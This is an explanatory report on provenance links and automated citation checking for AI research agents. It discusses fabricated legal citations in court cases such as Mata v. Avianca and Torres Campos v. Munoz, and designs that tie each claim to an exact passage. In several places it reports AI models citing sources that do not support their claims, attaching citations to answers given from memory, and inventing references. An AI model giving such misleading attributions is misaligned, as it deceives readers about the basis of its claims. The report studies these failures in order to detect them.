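# Provenance links and automated citation checking in reports written by AI agents

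## What a provenance link is and which errors it can expose

A provenance link is a stored connection between one factual claim in a report and the source the claim is based on, ideally the exact passage. Scholars have long made such links by hand, as footnotes and page references. The links have become a technical subject because AI systems now write long cited reports in minutes, and a citation in such a report can be well formed and lead to a real page that is irrelevant to the sentence it is cited for.

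Report agents are AI systems that search for sources, read them and write a long cited report with little human help. Their makers usually call them deep research agents. *SurveyWeave* (2026), a paper on automated literature surveys, names OpenAI Deep Research, Gemini Deep Research and Perplexity Deep Research as commercial examples.

### How a report agent produces its text

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce a research agent to a language model with three actions. It can search the web, which returns ranked titles, addresses and snippets; fetch a page, which returns the text; or stop. Before searching, the agent breaks the user's question into smaller ones, which the survey *Deep Research* (2025) calls query planning. It alternates between searching and fetching until it has a pool of evidence, then writes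 its report.

In most large systems, agents take notes between reading the sources and writing the report. In his weblog post *Anthropic*, Willison (2025) quotes the AI company's account of its own research system, in which a lead agent saves a plan to memory and starts several subagents that search in parallel and condense their findings for it. In the system behind *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), the writer works from a plan, one-page research notes and a numbered list of web addresses that other agents have verified, so it may be paraphrasing notes that already paraphrase the sources.

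Yu and colleagues write the last step as *r* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*q*, *D*), where *q* is the question, *D* the pool of evidence, *r* the report, and θ the model's trained weights, which hold what it learned in training. A sentence in *r* can come from a page in *D*, from a note that garbled the page, or from θ alone, and readers can't tell which from the prose. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 100 runs of each of two open frameworks, and it flagged agents for filling gaps in the evidence from memory in 25 runs of one and 80 of the other.

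A citation does not prove where a claim came from, because in many systems the model writes the citation too. In OpenAI's guide *Citation Formatting*, developers define what the model may cite, tell it which format to use, and extract the markers from its answer afterwards. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested how much such markers reveal about a claim's source. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages, typically a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original value had answered from memory. In the four largest of the six models tested, 89 to 100 per cent of the claims from memory carried a citation, compared with 93 to 98 per cent of the claims taken from the passages. For these models, the presence of a citation therefore gave almost no information about where a claim had come from. All six are small open models,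 well behind the ones in commercial agents, so the percentages may not transfer.

### Claim, source, passage, support

A claim is one factual statement that can be true or false by itself, and a single sentence often contains two or three. A source is the document behind the claim, such as a web page, a paper or a court judgment, and a passage is the part of the source that the claim relies on. A provenance link connects the claim to the source and, ideally, to the passage. According to Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, a system would have to store an identifier, an address, an excerpt and a timestamp for each source, and the wording and location in the report for each claim. It would also have to store the connection between them, with a label such as "supports" or "contradicts".

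A passage supports a claim when it gives a reader enough reason to accept the claim. A passage can be about the same topic as a claim without supporting it.

A cited document can also support a claim without being its origin. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that supports the answer. The output is identical to that of a model that used the document. A reader deciding whether to believe the sentence only needs to know whether the document supports it, but someone repairing the agent also needs to know where the claim came from.

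A silent error, finally, is an error that nothing in the output or the workflow signals to the people relying on it.

### Five questions for one sentence

Suppose a report agent writes, "Household water use in Tarnwick fell by 18 per cent in the two years after the town installed smart meters," and cites Tarnwick Water's *Annual Report 2024*, with a web address. (The town, the utility and the document are invented.) A person or a program can ask five questions about this sentence and its citation. Each question after the first assumes good answers to the earlier ones, except the last, which concerns the whole report.

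1. Does the source exist?
2. Can it be retrieved?
3. Is the passage in it?
4. Does the passage support the claim?
5. Does every claim that needs a source have one?

Tarnwick Water may never have published an annual report for 2024. The model has seen thousands of utilities' annual reports and can make up a title and an address that follow the same pattern. A fabricated source like this looks real on the page. Someone who works in the Tarnwick water business might doubt it, and occasionally a made-up reference has an impossible date. Otherwise, readers have to look the source up to find out that it doesn't exist, which is why invented cases could get into court filings.

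A document can also exist but be unreachable through its link. The utility may have rebuilt its website, leaving the agent's link stale, or the site may block automated visitors. Yu and colleagues list dead pages and anti-bot blocks among the errors that agents run into while reading. Clicking the link quickly reveals the problem, which the printed reference doesn't show, but doesn't explain it. The link test in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives a citation 1 if the address returns readable content and 0 if it returns an error, times out or blocks the visit, so an invented address and a stale one both score 0. Telling them apart requires a catalogue, a web archive or a snapshot, which is a copy of the source saved when the agent read it.

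The link might instead open the annual report, which has a chapter on smart meters but no figure for household use anywhere. The agent took the 18 per cent from a news item it read earlier, or from memory. A reader who skims the report will probably be reassured, because it is real and on topic. To find the error, someone has to look for a passage that supports the claim. Searching the text for "18" is not enough, because the report could state the same fact as a fall from 150 to 123 litres a day.

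In the worst case, "18 per cent" is in the document but describes peak summer demand or a forecast for 2027, so the source doesn't support the claim. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found this pattern in papers by AI agents that run their own experiments. They traced 256 numerical claims from 18 papers back to the agents' files. Of the claims without support, about four in five used a number that was in the files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. A check that only searches the files for the number accepted 87 to 95 per cent of these misattributed values. An annual report has fewer numbers than an experiment's result files, but enough for the same error to occur.

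Part of the cause is how systems match text. Rasheed and colleagues point out that similarity search retrieves documents that mention the same things as the claim, whether they confirm or refute it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a model can also choose its citation based on a shallow match. They asked a small open model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it answered correctly and cited the article on Heath Ledger. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available to it.

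Support was also the weakest point for report agents in a May 2026 study by Onweller and colleagues, which tested 14 models. The frontier models' links nearly always worked and mostly led to relevant pages, but the share of citations whose facts checked out ranged from 39 to 77 per cent.

The last question is the only one a reader can begin to answer without opening anything. Say the next sentence in the report is "Most of the saving came from leaks inside the home", with no citation. The gap is there to see. Even so, readers tend to let a nearby citation cover its neighbours, and the software of Onweller and colleagues does so by rule, assigning a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Gaps also hide inside sentences. The Tarnwick example contains at least two claims, that use fell and that the town had installed meters beforehand, and the annual report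 might support just one of them. (The word "after" nudges the reader towards a third, that the meters caused the fall.)

Rasheed and colleagues turn the last two questions into measures. Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace to a source. Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source entails the claim, judged by whether an entailment score passes a threshold. Both can be fairly high even when many claims lack support. Suppose a report has 40 claims that need a source, 30 of them carry one link each, and 24 of those links lead to supporting text. Coverage is 0.75 and soundness is 0.8, but 16 of the 40 claims have no link to supporting text.

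### Why visibility matters

A provenance link makes an agent's mistakes easier to find but doesn't prevent them. Suppose Tarnwick's annual report runs to 140 pages and the agent's report makes 60 claims that rest on documents like it. If finding each passage takes five minutes, a full check takes five hours, which few readers would do. If each claim comes with its passage and takes half a minute to check, the whole report takes half an hour. Rasheed and colleagues base their definition of an auditable agent on the requirement that independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them.

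While the report is still a draft, correcting it to say that the 18 per cent was a forecast means changing a few words. If nobody notices the error at that stage, the neighbouring town puts the figure into its own budget for meters, and the citation makes the number look better founded than it is. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that readers can question a human analyst about a report, but often never see the code, logs or intermediate files behind an agent's report. Adding a second agent as reviewer helps only partly. In the systems that Rasheed and colleagues describe, the reviewer often works from the same evidence trail as the writer, so it confirms that the report is consistent with itself but misses errors introduced earlier in the process.

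When a report shows which claims are unchecked, readers may assume those claims are false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues asked people to look at claims that their checking program could not certify, and they judged 57 per cent of them traceable in one sample and 72 per cent in another.

### Action logs and claim-level records

Many agents already keep a record of their work that is easy to mistake for provenance. According to OpenAI's *deep research* guide for developers, a finished run returns a list of the model's web actions, each marked as a search, the opening of a page or a search within a page, along with any code it ran, followed by the final message with its inline citations. The list is an action log, a history of what the agent did. It might show that the agent opened Tarnwick's annual report and searched it for "household", but it doesn't show which sentence of the final text, if any,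 rests on that visit.

Timestamped action logs are easy to collect and add little overhead. They can also be used to refute a citation. If the agent never opened the annual report, then at best it relied on the snippet in the search results, which Yu and colleagues list among the common failures of search agents. Defenders of logs argue that they give enough traceability, but a log cannot confirm a citation, because the agent may have opened the page and then misread or ignored it. Rasheed and colleagues add that rerunning the steps does not help, because the model may make different choices the second time. W3C PROV, the web standards body's general model for provenance, has the same limit. It records the entities, activities and agents that produced an output, but on its own it does not tie each claim to its evidence.

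A claim-level record links a sentence in the report to the source text it is based on. Some products have begun to offer this. According to Anthropic's documentation, its citation feature splits the supplied documents into chunks, which are single sentences by default, and returns an answer in blocks. Each block can contain a claim and a list of the specific locations that support it.

The record needs to stay attached to the claim when the text is passed to another step. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on 100 invented cases in which several web pages repeated a claim that came from one weak source. Asked directly, the model recognised the weakness in 97 cases. When the next step in the pipeline received only the model's written summary, 76 of the 100 final answers presented the claim as established. Attaching the model's own verdict to the summary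 reduced that number to 3.

Few records of either kind are public yet. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research, most of them in computing. Developers had released the code for 83 per cent of the systems, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for 38 per cent.

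## How fabricated case citations went unnoticed in court

Court rulings are the most detailed public record of how fabricated sources go unchecked, because a judge who discovers one usually explains in writing how it got there. The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury suit against an airline in a federal court in New York. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations and internal citations. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June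 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

The copies did not prove that the cases existed, because they came from the same source as the citations. The airline's lawyers challenged the cases, but in several later disputes the other side did not notice the fabrications, and in some of them a judge signed an order that cited an invented case.

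### The Twigg case

In March 2026 the California Court of Appeal decided Torres Campos v. Munoz, a dispute over a dog. The judges traced the path of one invented case in unusual detail. The State Bar of California's seminar materials, *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, include the full opinion.

Joan Torres Campos and Leslie Munoz ended their domestic partnership in 2022. Two years later, Torres Campos asked the family court in San Diego for shared custody of their dog, Kyra, and for visits. Munoz's cousin Roxanne Bonar, a lawyer, represented her for free.

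The earliest known source of the citation is a Reddit article on pet custody by a blogger and animal rescuer who used the name Sassafras Patterdale. The article described Marriage of Twigg (1984) 34 Cal.3d 926, a case that does not exist, as a "watershed" California Supreme Court decision requiring judges to consider the emotional well-being of the parties in custody disputes. The court never established where the blogger got the citation, so it is unknown whether an AI tool invented it. A paralegal friend sent the article to Munoz, and someone read it out at a family dinner where Bonar was present. Bonar was the first person in this sequence known to have had a professional duty to look the case up.

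Instead, she wrote a letter to Torres's lawyer to refuse shared custody, relying on Twigg and a second case, Marriage of Teegarden (1995) 33 Cal.App.4th 1572. Torres's side then had both citations in writing and a good reason to read the cases, since she had given them as grounds for the refusal.

Munoz then cited Twigg in a sworn declaration to the family court and said the precedent applied to pets. Torres disputed parts of her account in a reply declaration but did not mention that the case was fictional.

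In September 2024, a commissioner hearing the matter as a temporary judge made no visitation order and told Torres's lawyer to write up the ruling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) explains that some trial courts commonly have the parties draft orders. Torres's lawyer, who represented the losing side, drafted an order in which "the Court notes" Twigg and Teegarden, and the commissioner approved it as conforming to the oral ruling. Two more people had now handled the citations without looking them up. Nobody had made a transcript, and Bonar later could not recall whether anyone had argued the cases at the hearing. It is therefore unclear whether the commissioner had relied on them aloud or the drafter had copied them from the other side's papers.

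Torres appealed, but the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in August 2025 because he had not filed an opening brief. When he asked the court to reinstate it, Bonar cited both cases again in opposing the request, and the court denied it. Torres's lawyer did not point out that the two authorities were "invented case law" until a second request, at least eleven months after the hearing.

Bonar replied that both cases were "valid, published precedents" and accused the other side of inadequate database searches. For Twigg, she supplied two more citations, to other series of law reports, and a decision date of 5 July 1984. These details were also fictitious, and none came from the Reddit article. The judges then ordered her to produce a copy of Twigg from an official reporter, the published volumes of court decisions. She couldn't, and admitted that the case did not exist. At oral argument she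 conceded that the extra details might have come from AI tools, which she had been using because she had no paid research subscription.

She said she had not checked the citations because they were in the superior court's official record, so she had in effect assumed that someone "had already vetted" them. But Twigg was in that record because her own client's declaration had put it there, and the order only repeated it. James Mixon, the managing attorney of another district of the same appeal court, names this pattern in *Citation Laundering* (2026). The phrase fits because the invented case moved from a blogger to a lawyer's letter, a sworn statement and a signed order, and looked sounder at each stage although nobody had added any evidence for it.

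### What a lookup would have shown

Unlike a vague reference to "studies", a case citation already specifies exactly where to find its source. In "34 Cal.3d 926", 34 is the volume, "Cal.3d" is the third series of the California Supreme Court's official reports, and 926 is the page. Looking it up takes no legal judgement.

The citation for Twigg led to People v. Mozingo, a 1983 criminal case that has nothing to do with custody. A person or program checking only whether the citation led to a real document would have accepted it. The Teegarden citation had the opposite fault. There is a real Marriage of Teegarden, but it dates from 1986, is in a different volume, and concerns financial support for a husband with lupus. Someone searching by name alone would have found it and might have stopped there. Bonar did roughly that when challenged. She called the wrong year and volume a typographical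 mistake, then described the real decision as if it had been about emotional stability.

A useful lookup has to check that the named case appears at the cited location, using a source that the person making the claim does not control. When challenged, the lawyers in Mata and Bonar responded with more fabricated material. The Mata lawyers offered copies made by the tool that had invented the cases, and Bonar offered extra citations of unknown origin.

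The Court of Appeal held that a judge who relies in material part on fictional cases abuses the court's discretion, even if real law could have supported the same result. Torres still lost, and the order about the dog stands, because his lawyer had drafted the order and raised no objection before the commissioner signed it, which forfeited his right to complain. The judges fined Bonar $5,000, more than the fines of $1,500 and $1,750 in two earlier California cases, because she had insisted that Twigg was real after the warning and had never fully explained the added details.

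In Shahid v. Esaam (2025), a Georgia case that the judges cite, the appeal court reversed a trial court's order that contained fake citations, finding the order defective on its face. The difference in Torres Campos was who had done the drafting.

### When the other side does not look

Opposing lawyers may not catch fabricated quotations, even though they are supposed to have every incentive to find fault with each other's papers. In Noland v. Land of the Free, a California appeal decided in September 2025 (the opinion is among the same State Bar of California materials), Sylvia Noland's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, filed an opening brief with 23 quotations from case law, 21 of them fabricated. The defendants' lawyers answered her arguments on the merits and appear to have learned of the fabrications only when the court demanded an explanation.

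One likely reason opposing counsel missed the fabricated citations is that they didn't need to open the cases. A California Supreme Court decision directly contradicted Noland's main argument, so a lawyer who knew that decision could defeat the argument without reading the cases cited for it.

Most of the cases in the brief were real, which made the errors harder to spot than Twigg. For example, the brief attributed a quotation about "frivolous litigation tactics" to Heckert v. MacDonald. That case exists at the citation given, but it concerns a claim for attorney fees against an estate broker, and the words "frivolous" and "tactics" don't appear in the opinion. Confirming that the case existed would have reassured a reader, but searching the opinion for those words would have exposed the false quotation in seconds.

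Mostafavi told the court that he wrote the first drafts himself, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. Whatever those platforms flagged, the false quotations stayed in. The platforms used models from 2025 or earlier, and nothing in the opinion suggests that he had them open the cited cases, so the episode is weak evidence about checkers that do retrieve the source. The court fined him $10,000, payable to the court, and awarded nothing to the defendants' lawyers, partly because they had not alerted it to the problem.

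In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a federal case in Mississippi, both sides filed invented citations. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city to be paid for trying, unsuccessfully, to arrange financing for a solar project. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*, Judge Sharion Aycock reviewed the parties' briefs in November and could not find several of the authorities they cited. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi raised the matter on its own initiative, according to its *Order to Show Cause* (2025).

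Each side had an out-of-state lawyer and a local one, so four lawyers could have checked the citations, but a second signature on a brief added little checking. In June 2026 Judge Aycock removed all four from the case. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* lists fines of $3,500 and $2,500 for the out-of-state lawyers and $1,000 for each local lawyer. Aycock also barred the two out-of-state lawyers from appearing in her district for two years, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. She described the case as an example of the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp" when serving as local counsel.

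Judges' own offices have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors, including quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both drafts had gone onto the public docket before the usual review. Lawyers affected by a ruling tend to read it closely, which made these errors more likely to be noticed.

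Fabricated citations can end up in a ruling even after someone has pointed them out. The California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026) concerned a Fresno County order in favour of a man accused of abusing his son. Atkins (2026) reports in *Calif. Panel Reverses Order For Citing Atty's Bogus Case Law* that the trial judge incorporated the man's bogus citations into her ruling although she had been warned about them. The appeal court reversed the order in May 2026.

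### Errors from professional research tools

Better research tools do not remove the risk of errors. Mata's lawyers had a limited research subscription and Bonar had none, but paid services now include AI assistants that also make errors. These assistants write answers from retrieved documents, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives an error rate of 17 to 33 per cent, from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, and cites United States v. Farris, a 2026 decision of the federal appeal court for the Sixth Circuit, as an example of the problem in practice. The products have changed since they were tested, so these percentages should not be read as the error rate for current ones.

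Two entries in the database show that courts have treated lawyers who relied on such a service differently. Charlotin records that a declaration in Gharavi v. Google cited a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case that had come from Bloomberg Law. The judge accepted that the error was inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions. In Davis v. Marion County Juvenile Detention Center, a lawyer had to pay $2,000 for citing two fabricated cases. Charlotin lists the research service Fastcase as the tool used.

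Which tool produced the citation makes no difference to the reader of the filing. A respected supplier may well lower the chance of an error, but its name also gives people a reason not to look up the citation, much as the superior court's record gave Bonar a reason not to.

Searching for a case by name can now also mislead. Judges who expose an invented case usually print its citation in their opinion, so a search for the invented "Marriage of Twigg" can lead to a genuine, published decision of the California Court of Appeal. Someone in a hurry could take that as confirmation that the case exists. According to the UNC Law Library, the major legal research platforms have started to put warnings on cases that cite hallucinated authority.

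### What the count of caught cases can show

Charlotin started his database in April 2025 because he found little data on whether hallucinations in court were a real problem. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total on 23 November 2026 as 2,334 cases, up from the 1,522 shown on the database's page in late May.

Charlotin counts decisions, and he includes one if the court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations, apart from a few decisions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed, and he notes that there are necessarily more fake citations than his count covers. A single entry can also cover many errors (the one for Mata lists ten fabricated authorities), so the total is a poor measure of the number of bad citations.

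None of this yields an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants drafted with AI or how many fabricated citations went undetected. A comment on Social Science Space, written when the total was 719, called it a drop in the ocean of American litigation but added that the undetected cases are what make invented law dangerous. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right about the cases that courts have identified, but his database can't show how many they missed.

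In Mendez v. City of Topeka, a federal court in Kansas warned a man representing himself but did not determine whether his brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through PelAIkan, a reference checker he built, and it identified at least two, along with several misrepresented sources. This is only one brief, and Charlotin is reporting the results of his own tool. Still, running a checker over a random sample of filings could show how often they contain fabricated citations, because it does not depend on a judge noticing a problem first.

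Which cases appear in the database depends on where people look as well as where errors occur. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. According to the UNC Law Library, the database held 1,058 American cases by the start of June 2026, and in about 60 per cent of them the person at fault had no lawyer. Those litigants may make more errors, or judges may read their filings more warily. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee reached his hundredth case in October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026), but he counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so his total is not directly comparable with Charlotin's.

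The trend is also unclear. In February 2026 the federal appeal court for the Fifth Circuit (2026) cited the database and saw "no sign of abating". But by November the quarterly counts were falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

That explanation is plausible, since newer models can search for a case instead of recalling one. But the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if they cover the whole database. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712. More than 200 older decisions must have been added later, and decisions from autumn 2026 will presumably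 be added late too. Courts can also take months to rule on a faulty filing. And if the remaining errors are subtler than an invented case name, such as a false quotation from a real opinion, judges will catch a smaller share of them, and the count will fall even if errors are just as common.

### What courts now require

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn observed that lawyers kept filing invented cases despite standing orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Much of that effort went into warning lawyers about AI. The more recent rules focus on whether lawyers looked up the cases they cite, whichever tool they used.

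In Noland, the California judges said that no paper filed in any court should contain a citation that the responsible attorney "has not personally read and verified". Florida changed its court rules in 2026 to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by the UNC Law Library. The requirement that authorities exist would have stopped Twigg. Most of the cases in Noland were real, so its false quotations would fall under the requirement that authorities be accurately cited. It is less clear whether "accurately cited" also covers a real, correctly quoted case that does not support the argument. A lawyer who has read the case, as Noland requires, could at least notice that problem.

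California also has a standard for judges. Under Standard 10.80, in force since September 2025, judicial officers who use generative AI should take reasonable steps to verify the material, including anything others prepared on their behalf. A companion rule requires courts that permit generative AI to adopt similar policies for their staff. Eight days after deciding Torres Campos, the Court of Appeal amended its opinion to note that the standard, on its face, applies only when judges or their staff use AI. As far as the opinion shows, the commissioner had only signed a proposed order that a lawyer submitted. The judges wrote that verifying the citations in such orders is equally important, and they recommended that the state's Judicial Council consider rules on it.

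None of these decisions imposes a general duty to check an opponent's citations. Torres's lawyer had to verify Twigg because she had put it into a document of her own. But failing to check had consequences in court. Torres forfeited his best argument on appeal, and the defendants' lawyers in Noland received no compensation. This approach only partly helps a party with a modest budget, who must pay a lawyer to establish that a case does not exist when inventing it cost the other side almost nothing.

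Some judges have imposed checking requirements on individual offenders. Among the May 2026 decisions that Charlotin lists, a federal court in Missouri ordered a litigant to provide a certification with every future filing, and a county court in Oklahoma ordered an audit of a law firm's knowledge base. Having to certify a check may make people more careful, but the judge still has to take their word that they did it.

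Attached copies and hyperlinks would let the reader check citations directly. Rule 32.1(b) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure already requires a party to file a copy of any cited federal opinion that is not available in a publicly accessible electronic database. The rule was meant for obscure decisions and does not cover the ordinary published cases that most invented citations imitate. A copy must also come from a trustworthy source, which is why the judges in Torres Campos insisted on an official reporter.

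A hyperlink in a brief takes the reader to a source that the lawyer does not control. In Ko v. Li, an Ontario case from May 2025, Justice Fred Myers followed the links in a lawyer's written argument. Some opened unrelated cases, and one led to an error page.

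## Tying each claim to an exact passage

The links Justice Myers followed in Ko v. Li could at best have led him to the right judgment, and he would still have had to find the relevant paragraph. Links in agents' reports have the same weakness, and web pages, unlike most judgments, often change after the agent has read them. Solving both problems requires recording more than the page's address.

### The record for a single claim

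Suppose Tarnwick's annual report does support the sentence about household water use. A full provenance record could then look like this (the town and the details are invented).

| Field | Example | Check it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Claim text | "Household water use in Tarnwick fell by 18 per cent in the two years after the town installed smart meters" | Comparing the claim with the passage, and noticing later edits to the claim |
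| Source address | Web address of the *Annual Report 2024* | Whether the source exists and opens |
| Retrieval time | 14 March 2026, 10:42 | Which version the agent read |
| Snapshot and hash | Saved PDF; hash beginning 9f3c | Rereading the source after the page has changed, and confirming that the saved file is intact |
| Position | Page 37, characters 81,204 to 81,259 | Opening the source at the passage and reading around it |
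| Quoted words | "average household use fell from 150 to 123 litres a day" | Whether the passage is in the source |
| Relation | Supports | Whether the passage does what the record says, and where sources conflict |

Storing a copy of the claim text is useful because an editor might later change the sentence in the report. For example, shortening "household water use" to "water use" would make the claim much broader. Software can detect that the old check no longer applies only if it still has the old wording.

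A hash is a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file. Changing one character in the file changes the hash, so anyone who recomputes it and gets the same string has the file that the agent saved. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a case study that includes a long list of such hashes, notes that a match shows only that the file is the same, and that showing the file supports a claim takes separate evidence. For example, the lawyers in Mata could have hashed the opinions that ChatGPT invented, and the hashes would have matched.

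Saved copies of sources let people find mistakes long afterwards. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) archived all 17 sources for its audit, with hashes for 16. A full search of the archive, including tables and footnotes, found that one recorded quotation appeared nowhere in its source and was instead a sentence composed from a table cell. The paper excluded that source and released the archive so that readers can repeat the search without fetching the sources themselves.

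The position and the quoted words both identify the passage, so one can still locate it if the other fails. If the phrase occurs three times in the annual report, the position picks out the right one. If another program extracts the PDF's text slightly differently and every character number shifts, a search for the phrase still finds it.

In this example, the quotation doesn't contain the claim's figure of 18 per cent, so a reader has to work out that it was calculated as (150 − 123) / 150 = 0.18. *NumTrace* (2026), a method for auditing the numbers in financial agents' reports, records whether the agent copied or computed each number, and for a computed number it stores the formula and the location of each input. It also records what the number refers to (the entity, concept, period, unit and scope), both as the agent stated it and as the source has it. A mismatch between the two exposes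 the error that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found so often, a genuine number attached to the wrong metric. NumTrace's scorer uses reference answers for this comparison, but for an ordinary report somebody has to find these details in the source.

The quoted words also don't include the date the town installed its meters, so that part of the sentence needs its own link.

Without the relation field, a link to a council audit that put the fall at 11 per cent would look the same as the link to the annual report. The field can also mark a page that only explains what smart meters are as background, so nobody needs to check whether it supports the figure. But unlike the retrieval time or the hash, the relation is a judgement, usually made by the model, and it may be wrong.

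### Four ways to make the link

How far anyone can trust such a record depends on which fields the model fills in and which ones ordinary software does.

In the simplest design, the model writes the whole reference itself, and nothing prevents the reference from being wrong or invented. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited 75 papers written by five automated research systems, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of the systems took references from the model's memory. In one system's papers, 42 of 201 bibliography entries matched no real publication, and in the other's, 21 of 222 did not.

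Alternatively, each retrieved source gets a label, and the model may cite only by label. Software rejects any label that is not on the list of sources. This rules out fabricated sources as long as the list is accurate. ScientistOne, the system that Meng and colleagues built, takes every reference from a scholarly database, and none of its 337 references were invented. AutoResearchClaw also retrieves references, but the same bad entry appeared three times. It came from the system's hand-made list of classic papers, which gave a real paper an informal title instead of its actual one.

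Models don't always use the labels correctly. In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six set-ups of one open model with 30 billion parameters on 185 legal questions, giving each set-up the same instruction to cite by label. They counted an answer as strictly correct only if it reached the right conclusion, contained at least one label, and used only labels that matched one of the eight passages retrieved for the question. With plain prompting, 57.3 per cent of answers reached the right conclusion but only 38.4 per cent were strictly correct. When one agent researched and another wrote, the figures were 58.4 and 21.6 per cent.

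A valid label can still lead to the wrong passage, and a model that writes a quotation next to the label can get the words wrong. A third design prevents misquotation by having software copy the passage. *Deterministic Quoting* describes a version that Yeung and his colleagues at Invetech, a medical device design company, were developing for healthcare. They divide the source documents into chunks of about a paragraph and give each one a unique reference string. The model receives the relevant chunks with their strings and includes both string and quotation in its answer. Software then discards the model's quotation, looks up the string in the index, and inserts the original text. If the string is not in the index, the model made it up and the quotation is invalid.

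The reader sees the copied text in a blue box and the model's own prose outside it. The boxed text never passes through the model, so the model cannot alter it. Yeung acknowledges that the model may still choose an irrelevant passage and that its prose may be wrong. In a preliminary test with 60 items and ChatGPT 4, hallucinations appeared outside the box in 2 per cent of items, compared with 12 per cent for an ordinary system. The difference is about six items, and the test used a private dataset and a model that is now very old. The guarantee that the model hasn't altered the boxed text doesn't depend on this test, because it follows from how the software works.

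In the designs described so far, the model writes a sentence and then attaches a source to it. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) reverses this order. Its system selects relevant passages, plans which of them belong together in a sentence, and then writes one sentence at a time from the passages assigned to it. Choosing the sources first makes it harder for a model to answer from memory and then look for something to cite, as the one in Khan and Bhuyan's Joker experiment seems to have done.

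*Attributable by Construction* (2026) applies the idea to summaries of several documents. A model breaks each document into small claims and copies out a quotation for each. Models miscount characters, so software finds each quotation in the document and records its position. The system discards claims whose quotations cannot be found, then merges the rest.

Writing from chosen passages prevents sentences with no source, but the model can still add a detail from memory or combine two passages into a conclusion that neither supports. The method also drops some true claims because their quotations fail to match, and makes it hard to include points that don't appear in any single source.

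### Anthropic's Citations feature

Yeung's method takes a fair amount of programming, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic's new Citations API* when Anthropic released a similar ready-made feature. Anthropic's developer guide, *Citations*, describes roughly the following steps.

1. The developer sends documents along with a question and switches citations on, for all of the documents or none.
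2. Software extracts the text and splits it into sentences. Developers who want larger or smaller units can supply their own chunks.
3. The model reads the chunks and writes its answer, marking what it cites in an internal format.
4. Software converts each mark into a document number, a location and the cited text.
5. The developer gets the answer in blocks, each with its own list of citations.

The guide's example document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When asked about the grass, the model answers "green" and cites characters 0 to 20, which cover the first sentence and the space after it. For PDFs, the citation includes the cited words but gives only a range of pages as their location, so the developer has to search those pages for them.

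In a May 2026 version of the guide, Anthropic wrote that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". A pointer is valid if the document and the location exist in what the developer sent. The model therefore cannot cite a document it was never given. It also cannot misquote the extracted text, because software supplies the words.

The guarantee covers nothing outside those documents. If a developer had supplied the Reddit article about Marriage of Twigg and asked about pet custody, the feature could have returned a valid pointer to the sentence calling Twigg a "watershed" decision. The guarantee also doesn't cover the choice of documents, and Willison notes that developers still have to find the relevant ones themselves.

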